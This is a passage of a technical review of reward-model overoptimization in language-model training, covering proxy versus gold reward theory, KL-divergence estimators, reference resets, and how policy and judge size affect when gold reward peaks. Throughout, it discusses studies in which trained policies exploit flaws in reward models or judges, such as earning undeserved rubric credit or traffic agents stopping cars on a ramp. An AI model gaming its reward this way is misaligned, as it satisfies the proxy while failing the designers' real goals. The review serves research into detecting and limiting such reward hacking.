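In all the cases so far, gold reward stays at or above its starting value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a setting in which it can fall far below that value. An agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy reward. Both the proxy reward and the designer's true reward depend only on the outcome.

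Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment and does little harm, such as a robot that falls over because an untrained network controls it. The second is a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal, which may change the world in ways disastrous for people. They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

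Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the highest of these probabilities. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises further above the performance of an agent with an arbitrary goal.

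The paper explains the factor 1/a with a toy problem. Suppose each outcome belongs to one of a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Outcomes have independent rewards, so information about one group does not help with another, and the designer has to supply about a million times as much information as they would for a single known group.

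If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01 (including the theorem's allowance for variance), D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. If a is one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

The theorem depends heavily on rewards being independent. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters, and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The bound keeps its form, with *a* now denoting the probability of reaching a cluster. They argue that this probability could be just as small, but they assume that if one outcome in a cluster is attainable, all of them are. A reward model that learned a general rule, such as a preference for correct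 answers, could cover vast numbers of outcomes with little information. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that rewards are independent between clusters.

The result also assumes an agent that maximizes the proxy completely, so it describes only the end of the curve. A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, covers weak optimization. Under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed baseline if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that baseline. Together, the theorems are consistent with gold reward rising and then collapsing, but they do not show at what KL it peaks.

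*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a similar model, but gold reward plateaus instead of collapsing because the starting policy is different. Its reference policy is no better than a random choice from the pool, so a policy that follows useless information loses nothing. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the starting policy is much better than a random attainable outcome, so moving away from it risks a large loss. Their assumption seems closer to language models at very large KL, since a fine-tuned model writes far better responses than random text. At the small KL values that best-of-n can reach, every response still comes from the reference policy, so the model with a plateau is more plausible.

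### What is known about real reward models

If error is independent of gold reward, the tail of the error determines whether gold reward grows, levels off or returns to its starting value. Researchers can estimate this tail by sampling many responses and comparing their scores with standard distributions. Measuring the error requires both the proxy and gold rewards, but for human preferences researchers can observe only the proxy. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy is still strong evidence of light-tailed error, because heavy tails in the error would normally appear in the proxy too.

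They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama 7B-chat would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 in average reward, so the sequence is a very inefficient exploit. But the search covered a tiny part of the space and could have missed better ones.

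Tail estimates from other studies are not always comparable. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt to decide how aggressively to select responses. It first scales the proxy reward to between 0 and 1, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. A reward model could be heavy-tailed by this definition but light-tailed by that of Kwa and colleagues.

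If the error in these reward models were light-tailed and independent of quality, gold reward should keep rising, yet experiments have repeatedly found that it falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are dependent, because the features that reward models wrongly score highly also make responses worse. Alternatively, they suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed error, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models.

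If the error depends on a response's quality, gold reward can stop growing even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting gold reward at zero, while a direct calculation gives one standard deviation, but gold reward stops growing in either case. If the error is instead largest for bad responses, strong selection can reduce gold reward below its starting value.

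For best-of-n and similar sampling methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as KL increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under these conditions, once true reward has peaked in best-of-n sampling, it will not rise again. The result does not cover reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights.

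To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know the average gold reward of responses with extremely high proxy scores, which depends on both the tail of the error and how the error relates to quality. Ordinary sampling cannot reach the scores that matter most in a long run. A sample of 16,000 responses rarely contains anything less likely than about 1 in 16,000, which corresponds to 9.7 nats. If one response in a million were a severe exploit, 60,000 samples would have only a 6% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning at 100 nats can make far rarer responses common.

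## Does KL divergence still measure optimization in long runs?

The fitted curves and the theory both use KL to measure how much optimization a policy has undergone. This worked well in the 2022 experiments, where the reference policy stayed fixed and each curve covered a single optimization method. In long modern runs, responses can reach tens of thousands of tokens and developers may replace the reference policy partway through. The same KL can then represent very different amounts of optimization.

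### Estimating KL from samples

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute KL exactly, so developers estimate it from the responses that the policy generates during training. For each response they compute a ratio r, its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three quantities that one can average over the sample:

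k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The first, k1, comes from the definition of KL. It is correct on average but very noisy when the two policies are close. The second, k2, is less noisy there but has the wrong average. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. Because r averages exactly 1 over the current policy's responses, the added term leaves the average unchanged while canceling much of the noise.

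Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with KLs of 0.005 and 0.5 nats. k3 was less noisy than k1 in both tests. He concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2, because at 0.5 nats k3 was slightly less noisy and had no bias. If we extend his example to 10 nats, however, k3 becomes far noisier than k1. In the table, noise is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true KL.

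| True KL | Noise of k1 | Bias of k2 | Noise of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 20 | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 nats | 2 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 10 nats | 0.45 | 500% | 2,200 |

At large KL, the average of r depends on responses that the reference policy often writes and the current policy almost never does. A finite sample usually misses these responses, so the k3 estimate can be up to 1 nat too low, and it jumps when the sample includes one.

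Amini, Vieira and Cotterell found this problem in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews (*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, 2025). The true KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They traced k3's noise to negative reviews, which the model had almost stopped writing. They attributed its low average to numerical instability, though a sample with too few negative reviews would also lower it.

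Reinforcement learning code usually applies the estimator to each token and sums the results. The probabilities of a single token tend to change little, so k3 works much better there. Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. Their estimate is never negative, and the change lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

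An estimator that measures KL correctly can still make a poor penalty, because training uses its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding k1 to the training loss instead gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt, puts k3 in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the k3 loss gives the gradient of a different KL, which averages over the reference policy's tokens instead of the current policy's.

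When Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, k1 in the loss was often unstable and k3 in the reward caused collapse, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable. All four combinations give biased gradients if the responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they do when generation and training run in parallel. Two runs with the same penalty coefficient may therefore stay at quite different distances from the reference policy.

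### KL per token and per response

The KL of a response is the sum of each token's KL given the text before it. If each token contributes 0.01 nats on average, a 500-token answer has a KL of 5 nats and a 30,000-token answer has a KL of 300 nats.

With α/β = 3, the logarithmic formula peaks at about 55 nats. Although the average change per token is the same for both policies, the formula predicts that the one writing short answers has 66% of the peak gain and is still improving, while the one writing long answers is well past the peak and has only 35%.

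Using KL per token wouldn't solve the problem. If the peak for 500-token answers is at 55 nats, that is 0.11 nats per token, and the same rate would put the peak for 30,000-token answers at 3,300 nats. The 2022 study did not vary response length separately, so we can't tell from its curves whether the peak for long answers is nearer 55 or 3,300 nats.

Whether KL divergence still measures optimization in long runs probably depends on which tokens change. When a program checks only the final answer, the reasoning before it affects the reward only through that answer. The KL between the distributions of final answers cannot exceed the KL between the full responses, and it may be far smaller. For example, going from 50% to 99% correct on a yes-or-no question is a KL of 0.64 nats in the answer, even if the KL in the reasoning is hundreds of nats.

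Response length also changes during training. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), responses grew until they hit a 2,048-token limit, then shortened and settled. KL fluctuated after responses hit the limit and later stabilized. At a constant KL per token, doubling the length doubles the KL per response, so a developer needs both KL per token and KL per response to tell whether the policy's token probabilities have shifted further or its responses have only become longer.

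### How KL grows with training steps

If KL kept growing with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in the 2022 runs without a penalty, a run ten times as long would have a hundred times the KL. A policy that peaked at 55 nats would reach 5,500 after ten times as many steps, far into the range where the fitted curves predict large losses.

A KL divergence of 5,500 nats is hardly possible for short answers. Over 500 tokens, it is 11 nats per token, so the policy's typical token would have a probability of at most 1 in 60,000 under the reference policy. That rules out anything resembling normal language. Over 30,000 tokens, it is only 0.18 nats per token, and the text could still be readable.

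We'd expect KL to grow quadratically if every update pushes the policy in the same direction, since ten equal small steps then produce 100 times the KL of one. If the steps went in unrelated directions, as in a random walk, KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps, and the tenfold run would end at 550 nats instead of 5,500.

Training settings and policy size also affect how fast KL grows. PPO discourages large changes from the most recent policy, and Gao and colleagues note that this makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy after the same number of steps. Many training recipes reduce the learning rate over time, which should slow the growth further.

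Recent papers offer mostly qualitative evidence. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that a single update on the policy's own responses can move the policy only a short distance. It also reports that the change in KL stayed bounded during a run using *DAPO*, which has no KL penalty. That is evidence against unlimited quadratic growth, but thousands of small steps can still add up to a large total. To test the 2022 pattern, researchers would need to publish KL values measured from a fixed reference policy over thousands of steps without a KL penalty, along with response lengths.

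### Movement without optimization

KL counts every change in the policy's behavior, whether or not it affects the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise KL without raising either proxy or gold reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially. The table gives the KL of four hypothetical changes, assuming the policy is otherwise unchanged.

| Change | Frequency under the reference policy | Frequency after training | KL |
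|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a harmless stock phrase | 0.1% | 100% | 6.9 nats |
| Uses an exploit | 0.1% | 50% | 2.8 nats |
| Uses an exploit | 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 nats |
| Gives the best available response | 17% | 0% | 0.18 nats |

The harmless phrase adds more than twice as much KL as an exploit that appears in half of all responses. Losing the best response barely increases KL, because KL averages over the responses the policy now produces and gives no direct weight to those it has stopped producing.

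Harmless changes to the policy have more time to accumulate over a long run. If they account for most of the KL, the fitted curve will predict a decline that does not happen. If the policy instead finds a common exploit early, gold reward may fall at a KL where the curve still predicts improvement.

### Resetting or removing the reference

Developers of long runs often find that a penalty for moving away from the initial policy hinders training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours, using programs to score its answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. Their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, but as training continued, the penalty could still come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates became smaller.

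Their solution was a hard reset, which made a recent copy of the policy the new reference and cleared the optimizer's stored state. Training consisted of eight successive runs, and they typically reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, progress stalled and KL suddenly spiked. After the first reset, validation scores improved again.

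The resets may not fully explain the result, because Liu and colleagues also added training data, penalized responses that failed to stop, and changed how many responses they sampled per prompt between runs. The length of the training is also uncertain. They describe it as stable over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU-hours on their 32 GPUs is only about 500 hours. Even if each of the four weight updates per batch counts as a step, 200,000 steps would leave 36 seconds to generate, score and train on a batch of 4,096 responses, so the actual number was probably lower.

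Other recipes have no KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero because earlier work found it can be harmful when the reward is exact, though its runs last only 140 steps. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write GPU code over several turns, found that reward plateaued with a coefficient of 0.001, so it dropped the penalty and limited the size of the gradients instead.

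Removing the KL penalty can also make training collapse, as happened to GRPO in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) on tasks where the reward was sparse and came only at the end. But those models trained from scratch, and the penalty measured KL from the policy that generated the latest batch, so it limited recent changes rather than total distance from the initial policy.

After a reset, the reported KL returns to zero even though the policy has not moved back. Suppose each of eight runs ends 9 nats from its own reference, or d = 3. The training log then shows 9 nats at the end of the last run, regardless of how far the final policy is from the original. If the runs all move the policy in the same direction and their d values add, that distance is d = 24, or a KL of 576 nats. If their directions are unrelated, the KL from the original is about 72 nats. If later runs undo earlier changes,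 it could be close to zero.

Putting that 9 into a curve fitted to KL from the initial policy would give a meaningless forecast. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original weights and using them to compute the probabilities of a sample of current responses. This takes little compute because the old model does not need to generate anything.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer an explanation for why a fixed reference can stall training. They define a policy's coverage as the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so lower values are better. A policy that gives an optimal response one time in six on every prompt has a coverage of 6.

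They analyze REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on. In its most basic form, it changes each response's unnormalized log-probability in proportion to the response's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A common, fairly good response can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

For example, suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) 10% of the time, a slightly worse one (reward 0.9) 80% of the time, and a useless one (reward 0) 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.82. The update is proportional to 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the best response and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the slightly worse one. After a small update the average reward is higher, but the best response is less likely.

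Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this kind of loss becomes extreme. The initial policy has a coverage of at most 6, and the algorithm uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. To get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, the policy must first pass through a stage where its coverage is exponentially large in 1/√ε. The average reward rises throughout, but the optimal response becomes so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the number of steps needed also grows exponentially.

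A KL penalty toward the initial policy does not prevent this. The policy can come within ε of the maximum only if the penalty's coefficient is roughly as small as ε. With a coefficient that small, the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after coverage has become exponentially bad. This fits the last row of the table above, where a policy that stops giving a response that initially had a one-in-six probability moves by only 0.18 nats.

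Resetting the reference allows a much stronger penalty. At each stage, the policy maximizes reward minus 1/η times the KL from the latest reference, where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t stages,

π_t(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(tη × reward of y)

After t stages, the policy is the same one that maximizes reward in a single stage with a KL penalty t times weaker. Each stage changes the policy only slightly, but the total distance from the original policy keeps growing. In the exact case, the gap to the maximum reward is at most log(C)/(ηt), where C is the initial policy's coverage.

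The result still holds, with 2C in place of C, if the policy solves each stage closely enough. For most prompts, every policy along the way is then at least half as likely as the initial policy to give an optimal response. With C = 6 and η = 1, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 249 resets. Liu and colleagues used far fewer resets, so their procedure only loosely resembles the theoretical one.

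Huang and colleagues also prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid exponential slowdowns. The proofs assume that reward is a linear function of a fixed set of features and that training adjusts only the weights on those features, whereas real training also changes the features themselves.

The theory also has no separate proxy and gold reward, so its theorem does not cover what happens to gold reward. If the policy is trained on an imperfect proxy, the responses that score as optimal may be exploits, and preserving coverage keeps those exploits available. Resets could then help the policy find the proxy's errors sooner.

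### Other yardsticks

Gao and colleagues suggest using the proxy reward to measure optimization, since training maximizes it. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward than at equal KL. The proxy reward also keeps its meaning after a reset. However, reward models use different scales, and a verifiable reward has a ceiling. Once a policy passes 99% of its tests, the score can hardly rise, even if further training changes how the policy passes them.

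Another option is to add up the movement between successive policies, which also works across resets. The result depends on whether one adds the KLs or their square roots. Suppose a run takes 1,000 steps of 0.001 nats each. The KLs add up to 1 nat, but if all the steps go in the same direction, the final policy is about 1,000 nats from the start. Splitting each step into two half-sized steps would also halve the sum of the KLs without changing the final policy.

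Adding the square roots avoids that problem. The total is about 32 in both cases, which matches the final d if the policy moved in a straight line. But the total is also 32 if the policy moved in random directions and ended only 1 nat from where it started. Cumulative distance therefore overstates optimization in noisy runs. Comparing it with d from the original policy would show how much of the movement canceled out.

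Like the Rényi divergence, chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to responses that have become much more likely. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference policy, averaging this ratio over the current policy's responses, and subtracting 1. Average gold reward can change by at most the standard deviation of gold reward under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, whether or not rewards are normally distributed.

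That guarantee is often too loose to be informative. For best-of-1,000, chi-squared is about 499, so the guarantee allows a gain of 22 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 from the KL formula for normal rewards. In a long run, chi-squared may also be impossible to estimate. For normal distributions like Schulman's, a KL of 100 nats corresponds to a chi-squared of about e^200, and almost all of it comes from responses too rare to appear in any sample. Chi-squared also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. In the earlier table, the harmless stock phrase has a chi-squared of 999, while the harmful exploit used in half of responses has a chi-squared of about 249.

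Training steps and compute are easy to record and don't depend on a reference policy, but they are hard to compare between runs. One step in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* uses 8,192 responses and eight weight updates, while a step in *Scaling Up RL* generally uses 4,096 responses and four updates, with a learning rate at least twice as high. Generating a 30,000-token response takes at least 60 times as much compute as generating a 500-token one, although a program that checks only the final answer gives each a single score.

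## Do larger policies overoptimize sooner?

The fitted curves come mostly from small policies. If a larger policy finds a reward model's weaknesses faster, those curves will predict the peak too late for a frontier model. "Faster" could mean at a lower KL or after fewer training steps, and these measures can give different answers because policies of different sizes move away from the reference policy at different speeds. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the KL at the peak. Raychev and colleagues found that it greatly changed the number of steps needed to reach the peak, but only with one of the two kinds of judge they tried.

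### The 2022 comparison

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, although they note that one might expect the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which they treat as a sign of how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was also almost the same. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

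The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before the peak, most visibly under best-of-n. Since α/β sets the distance at which gold reward peaks, a smaller gain that peaks at the same distance means that α and β were both lower by about the same proportion. If the peak stayed at the same distance for every policy size, a developer could locate it with a small policy and stop optimizing a large one at the same KL.

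The best-of-n runs are a weak test of whether more capable policies exploit a proxy sooner. Their KL depends only on n, so the result means that gold reward peaked at about the same number of samples for both policies. The PPO runs are more informative because those policies could learn from high scores, which the best-of-n policies could not. The larger policy's KL grew more slowly in the PPO runs, so a peak at the same KL must have come after more steps.

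Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on work by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who view RLHF as Bayesian inference. The initial policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this view, policy size affects only the prior, and a larger model may just imitate the human demonstrations more accurately.

This explanation describes the policy that perfect optimization would reach, but a real run can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it. A more capable policy might sample a subtle exploit that a weaker one would almost never produce. Gao and colleagues call the explanation a possible hypothesis and caution that they may have missed a trend because they tested only two policy sizes.

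### Policies trained by generative judges

Four years later, in October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported a wider sweep using the Qwen3 family of open models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge then relabeled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and they trained proxy judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

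Each proxy has two versions. Answer-only judges give a verdict immediately and were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the gold verdicts. Thinking judges write out their reasoning first and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the gold verdict. The two versions therefore differ in training method as well as format.

The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO, which collects new comparisons throughout training instead of using a fixed set as ordinary DPO does. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The proxy compared each pair in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs for which the two results canceled out. The update then raised the probability of the winning story relative to the losing one.

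Runs lasted about 460 steps. Every 10 steps, the researchers saved a set of stories. They had the gold judge compare these with stories from other policies and other points in training, then converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, larger policies reached their highest gold rating earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of the run. The largest policy still had the highest peak in this sweep, so it would have been the best choice for a developer who knew when to stop training.

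In the 4-billion-parameter run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320, then fell to 501 by the final step, 460. Over the same steps, its rating under its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The 302-point drop in gold rating means that the gold judge would prefer a story from the final policy to one from the peak policy only about 15% of the time.

With answer-only judges, Raychev and colleagues did not see larger policies peak earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating, 1,736, at step 450, and the 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest, 1,488, at step 420. The smallest policy's highest rating was 1,013. The two larger policies might have peaked later if training had continued, so the result only rules out an early peak like the one at step 130.

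The thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of human stories, but the answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the answer-only advantage grew with policy size, from −35 points for the smallest policy to 113, 135 and then 302 for the largest. The intervals are wide, but the pattern suggests that flaws in the thinking judge hurt larger policies more.

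### The size of the judge

Raychev and colleagues also varied the judge while keeping the policy at 4 billion parameters. With answer-only judges, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Enlarging the judge can apparently help even when it is already bigger than the policy. Thinking judges also improved with size overall, but the peak was slightly higher with the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

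Larger thinking judges seem to have delayed the peak as well. The table orders the runs by the policy's size relative to the judge's.

| Policy | Thinking judge | Policy size / judge size | Step with the highest gold rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | 0.15 | Near the end |
| 4B | 14B | 0.29 | 440 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 0.43 | Near the end |
| 4B | 8B | 0.5 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | About 320 |
| 8B | 4B | 2 | About 130 |

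In the table, the peak came well before the end of training only when the policy was at least as large as its judge. The table omits the two smallest judges, whose peak steps appear only in plots, and it combines peaks from separate sets of ratings, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the results suggest that with thinking judges, when the peak comes may depend on the policy's size relative to the judge's, not on the policy's size alone.

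The better way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse, averaging 1,645 against 1,513 over each run's five best measurements. With thinking judges, the larger judge and smaller policy did better, by 1,488 to 1,402.

Each curve comes from a single run, so another random seed could move the peaks, and the ratings are noisy. In the 4-billion-parameter thinking run, the gold rating dropped 76 points between steps 450 and 460, while in a similar run with an untrained judge it rose 128 points over the same ten steps. Noise of this size could easily move a peak by several measurements, though the peaks at steps 130 and 320 are 19 measurements apart. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner,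 but say they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. They tested only creative writing and one model family, and their gold judge is itself an answer-only model, which may favor policies trained by answer-only judges.

### Size comparisons in other settings

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported the opposite effect of size. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to much higher KL than the larger models and overoptimized almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. It showed little or none with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. All three sizes tended to get worse after the first quarter of the training data, about 180 steps, but each run had too few evaluations to show which size peaked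 first.

These methods treat the change in a response's log-probability as its reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models overoptimize less, and the same effect could explain this result. The policies also learned from a fixed set of comparisons and never received feedback on their own summaries, so training could not reinforce any exploit that appeared in those summaries.

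The study did find one way in which small models learn a cruder reward. The length of a summary explained much more of the change in its log-probability in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models. The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. A larger model might make fewer mistakes of this kind but still be better at exploiting mistakes in a reward it didn't learn itself.

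Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained much larger policies, of 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gains also shrank with policy size with a 200-billion-parameter reward model. This agrees with the smaller gains that Gao and colleagues saw for larger policies. However, larger policies answer more questions correctly before training, so they have less room to improve even with a perfect reward.

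Hou and colleagues did not measure a gold-reward curve for each policy size, so their results do not show which policies peaked first. In longer runs with the 9-billion-parameter policy, the training reward kept rising while benchmark scores improved quickly and then leveled off. A larger reward model helped that policy on reasoning tasks, but the smaller one did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, possibly because the larger one had fitted noise in the human preference data.

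More recently, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the judge fixed and varied only the policy. It trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave credit for each criterion the answer met. A panel of three much stronger models checked answers against the same criteria but did not affect training.

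All three policies ended with similar training rewards, and the larger ones earned more credit from the panel. As training went on, the weak judge credited the policies with meeting additional criteria, and the panel rejected a growing share of these. That share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes, so by this measure the larger policies exploited the weak judge no faster or slower than the smaller ones. This doesn't mean the panel's reward fell, since a policy can earn some credit it doesn't deserve while its answers improve overall.

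The strongest evidence that more capable policies do worse comes from outside language modeling. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin and play an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and the drop was abrupt in four of those five.

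In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left their passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues saw similar effects when they increased capability in other ways. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it.

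These agents started from random weights, so a small network may have been unable to represent the harmful strategy. A language model starts with a wide range of behavior learned from text. Pan and colleagues mostly compared agents of different sizes after training, so their results show that a larger agent can end up with lower true reward, but not that its true reward peaks after fewer steps.

### Whether the results conflict

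The table lists what each comparison found as the policy grew.

| Source | Policy sizes | Source of the reward | Result for larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Reward models of 12M and 3B | Peak at about the same KL, smaller gain |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B thinking judge | Peak after fewer steps |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B answer-only judge | Higher gold rating, no early peak |
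| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | 1B to 6.9B | The policy's own log-probabilities | Less overoptimization |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | Reward models of 32B and 200B | Smaller benchmark gains |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | 7B to 32B | GPT-4o-mini | Undeserved credit grew at a similar rate |
| Pan and colleagues | Small networks | Hand-written rewards | Lower true reward in 5 of 9 cases |

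The first two rows appear to conflict, but they give the peak in different units. Gao and colleagues located it in KL, while Raychev and colleagues located it in steps and have no KL records reliable enough to convert between the two. Suppose d grows in proportion to the number of steps. The larger policy's peak at step 130 and the smaller policy's peak at step 320 would then fall at the same KL if the larger policy had about six times the KL of the smaller one after the same number of steps. That is possible, since all the policies used the same learning rate, which may have changed the larger ones more. But in the 2022 PPO runs, the larger policy moved away from its starting point more slowly.

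The algorithms also differ. PPO learns from the size of each reward, while online DPO learns only which of two stories was preferred. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in this comparison, whereas DPO's loss has a built-in constraint toward the reference policy. Nobody has run the same size sweep with both algorithms, so the effect of the algorithm is unknown.

There is stronger evidence that the kind of judge matters. In a single study, replacing thinking judges with answer-only ones removed the early peaks, while the policies and the algorithm stayed the same. The reward models of 2022 were like the answer-only judges in that they gave a score without writing out any reasoning, and larger policies did not peak early with either.

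The ratio of policy size to judge size cannot explain the conflict on its own. With the 12-million-parameter proxy, Gao and colleagues' 2022 policies were 100 and 500 times as large as their reward model, and the peak hardly moved. With the 3-billion-parameter proxy, the ratios were 0.4 and 2, close to the range in which Raychev and colleagues saw the peak move from the end of the run to step 130. If the ratio alone set the KL at the peak, Gao and colleagues should have seen a clear shift with this proxy too.

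Qwen3 models, released in 2025, are also far more capable than GPT-3 models of similar size. A capability threshold could therefore lie between the policies in the two experiments, even though their parameter counts overlap. The current evidence can't separate this possibility from the differences in judge, algorithm and measure of optimization.

### How far the tests are from frontier models

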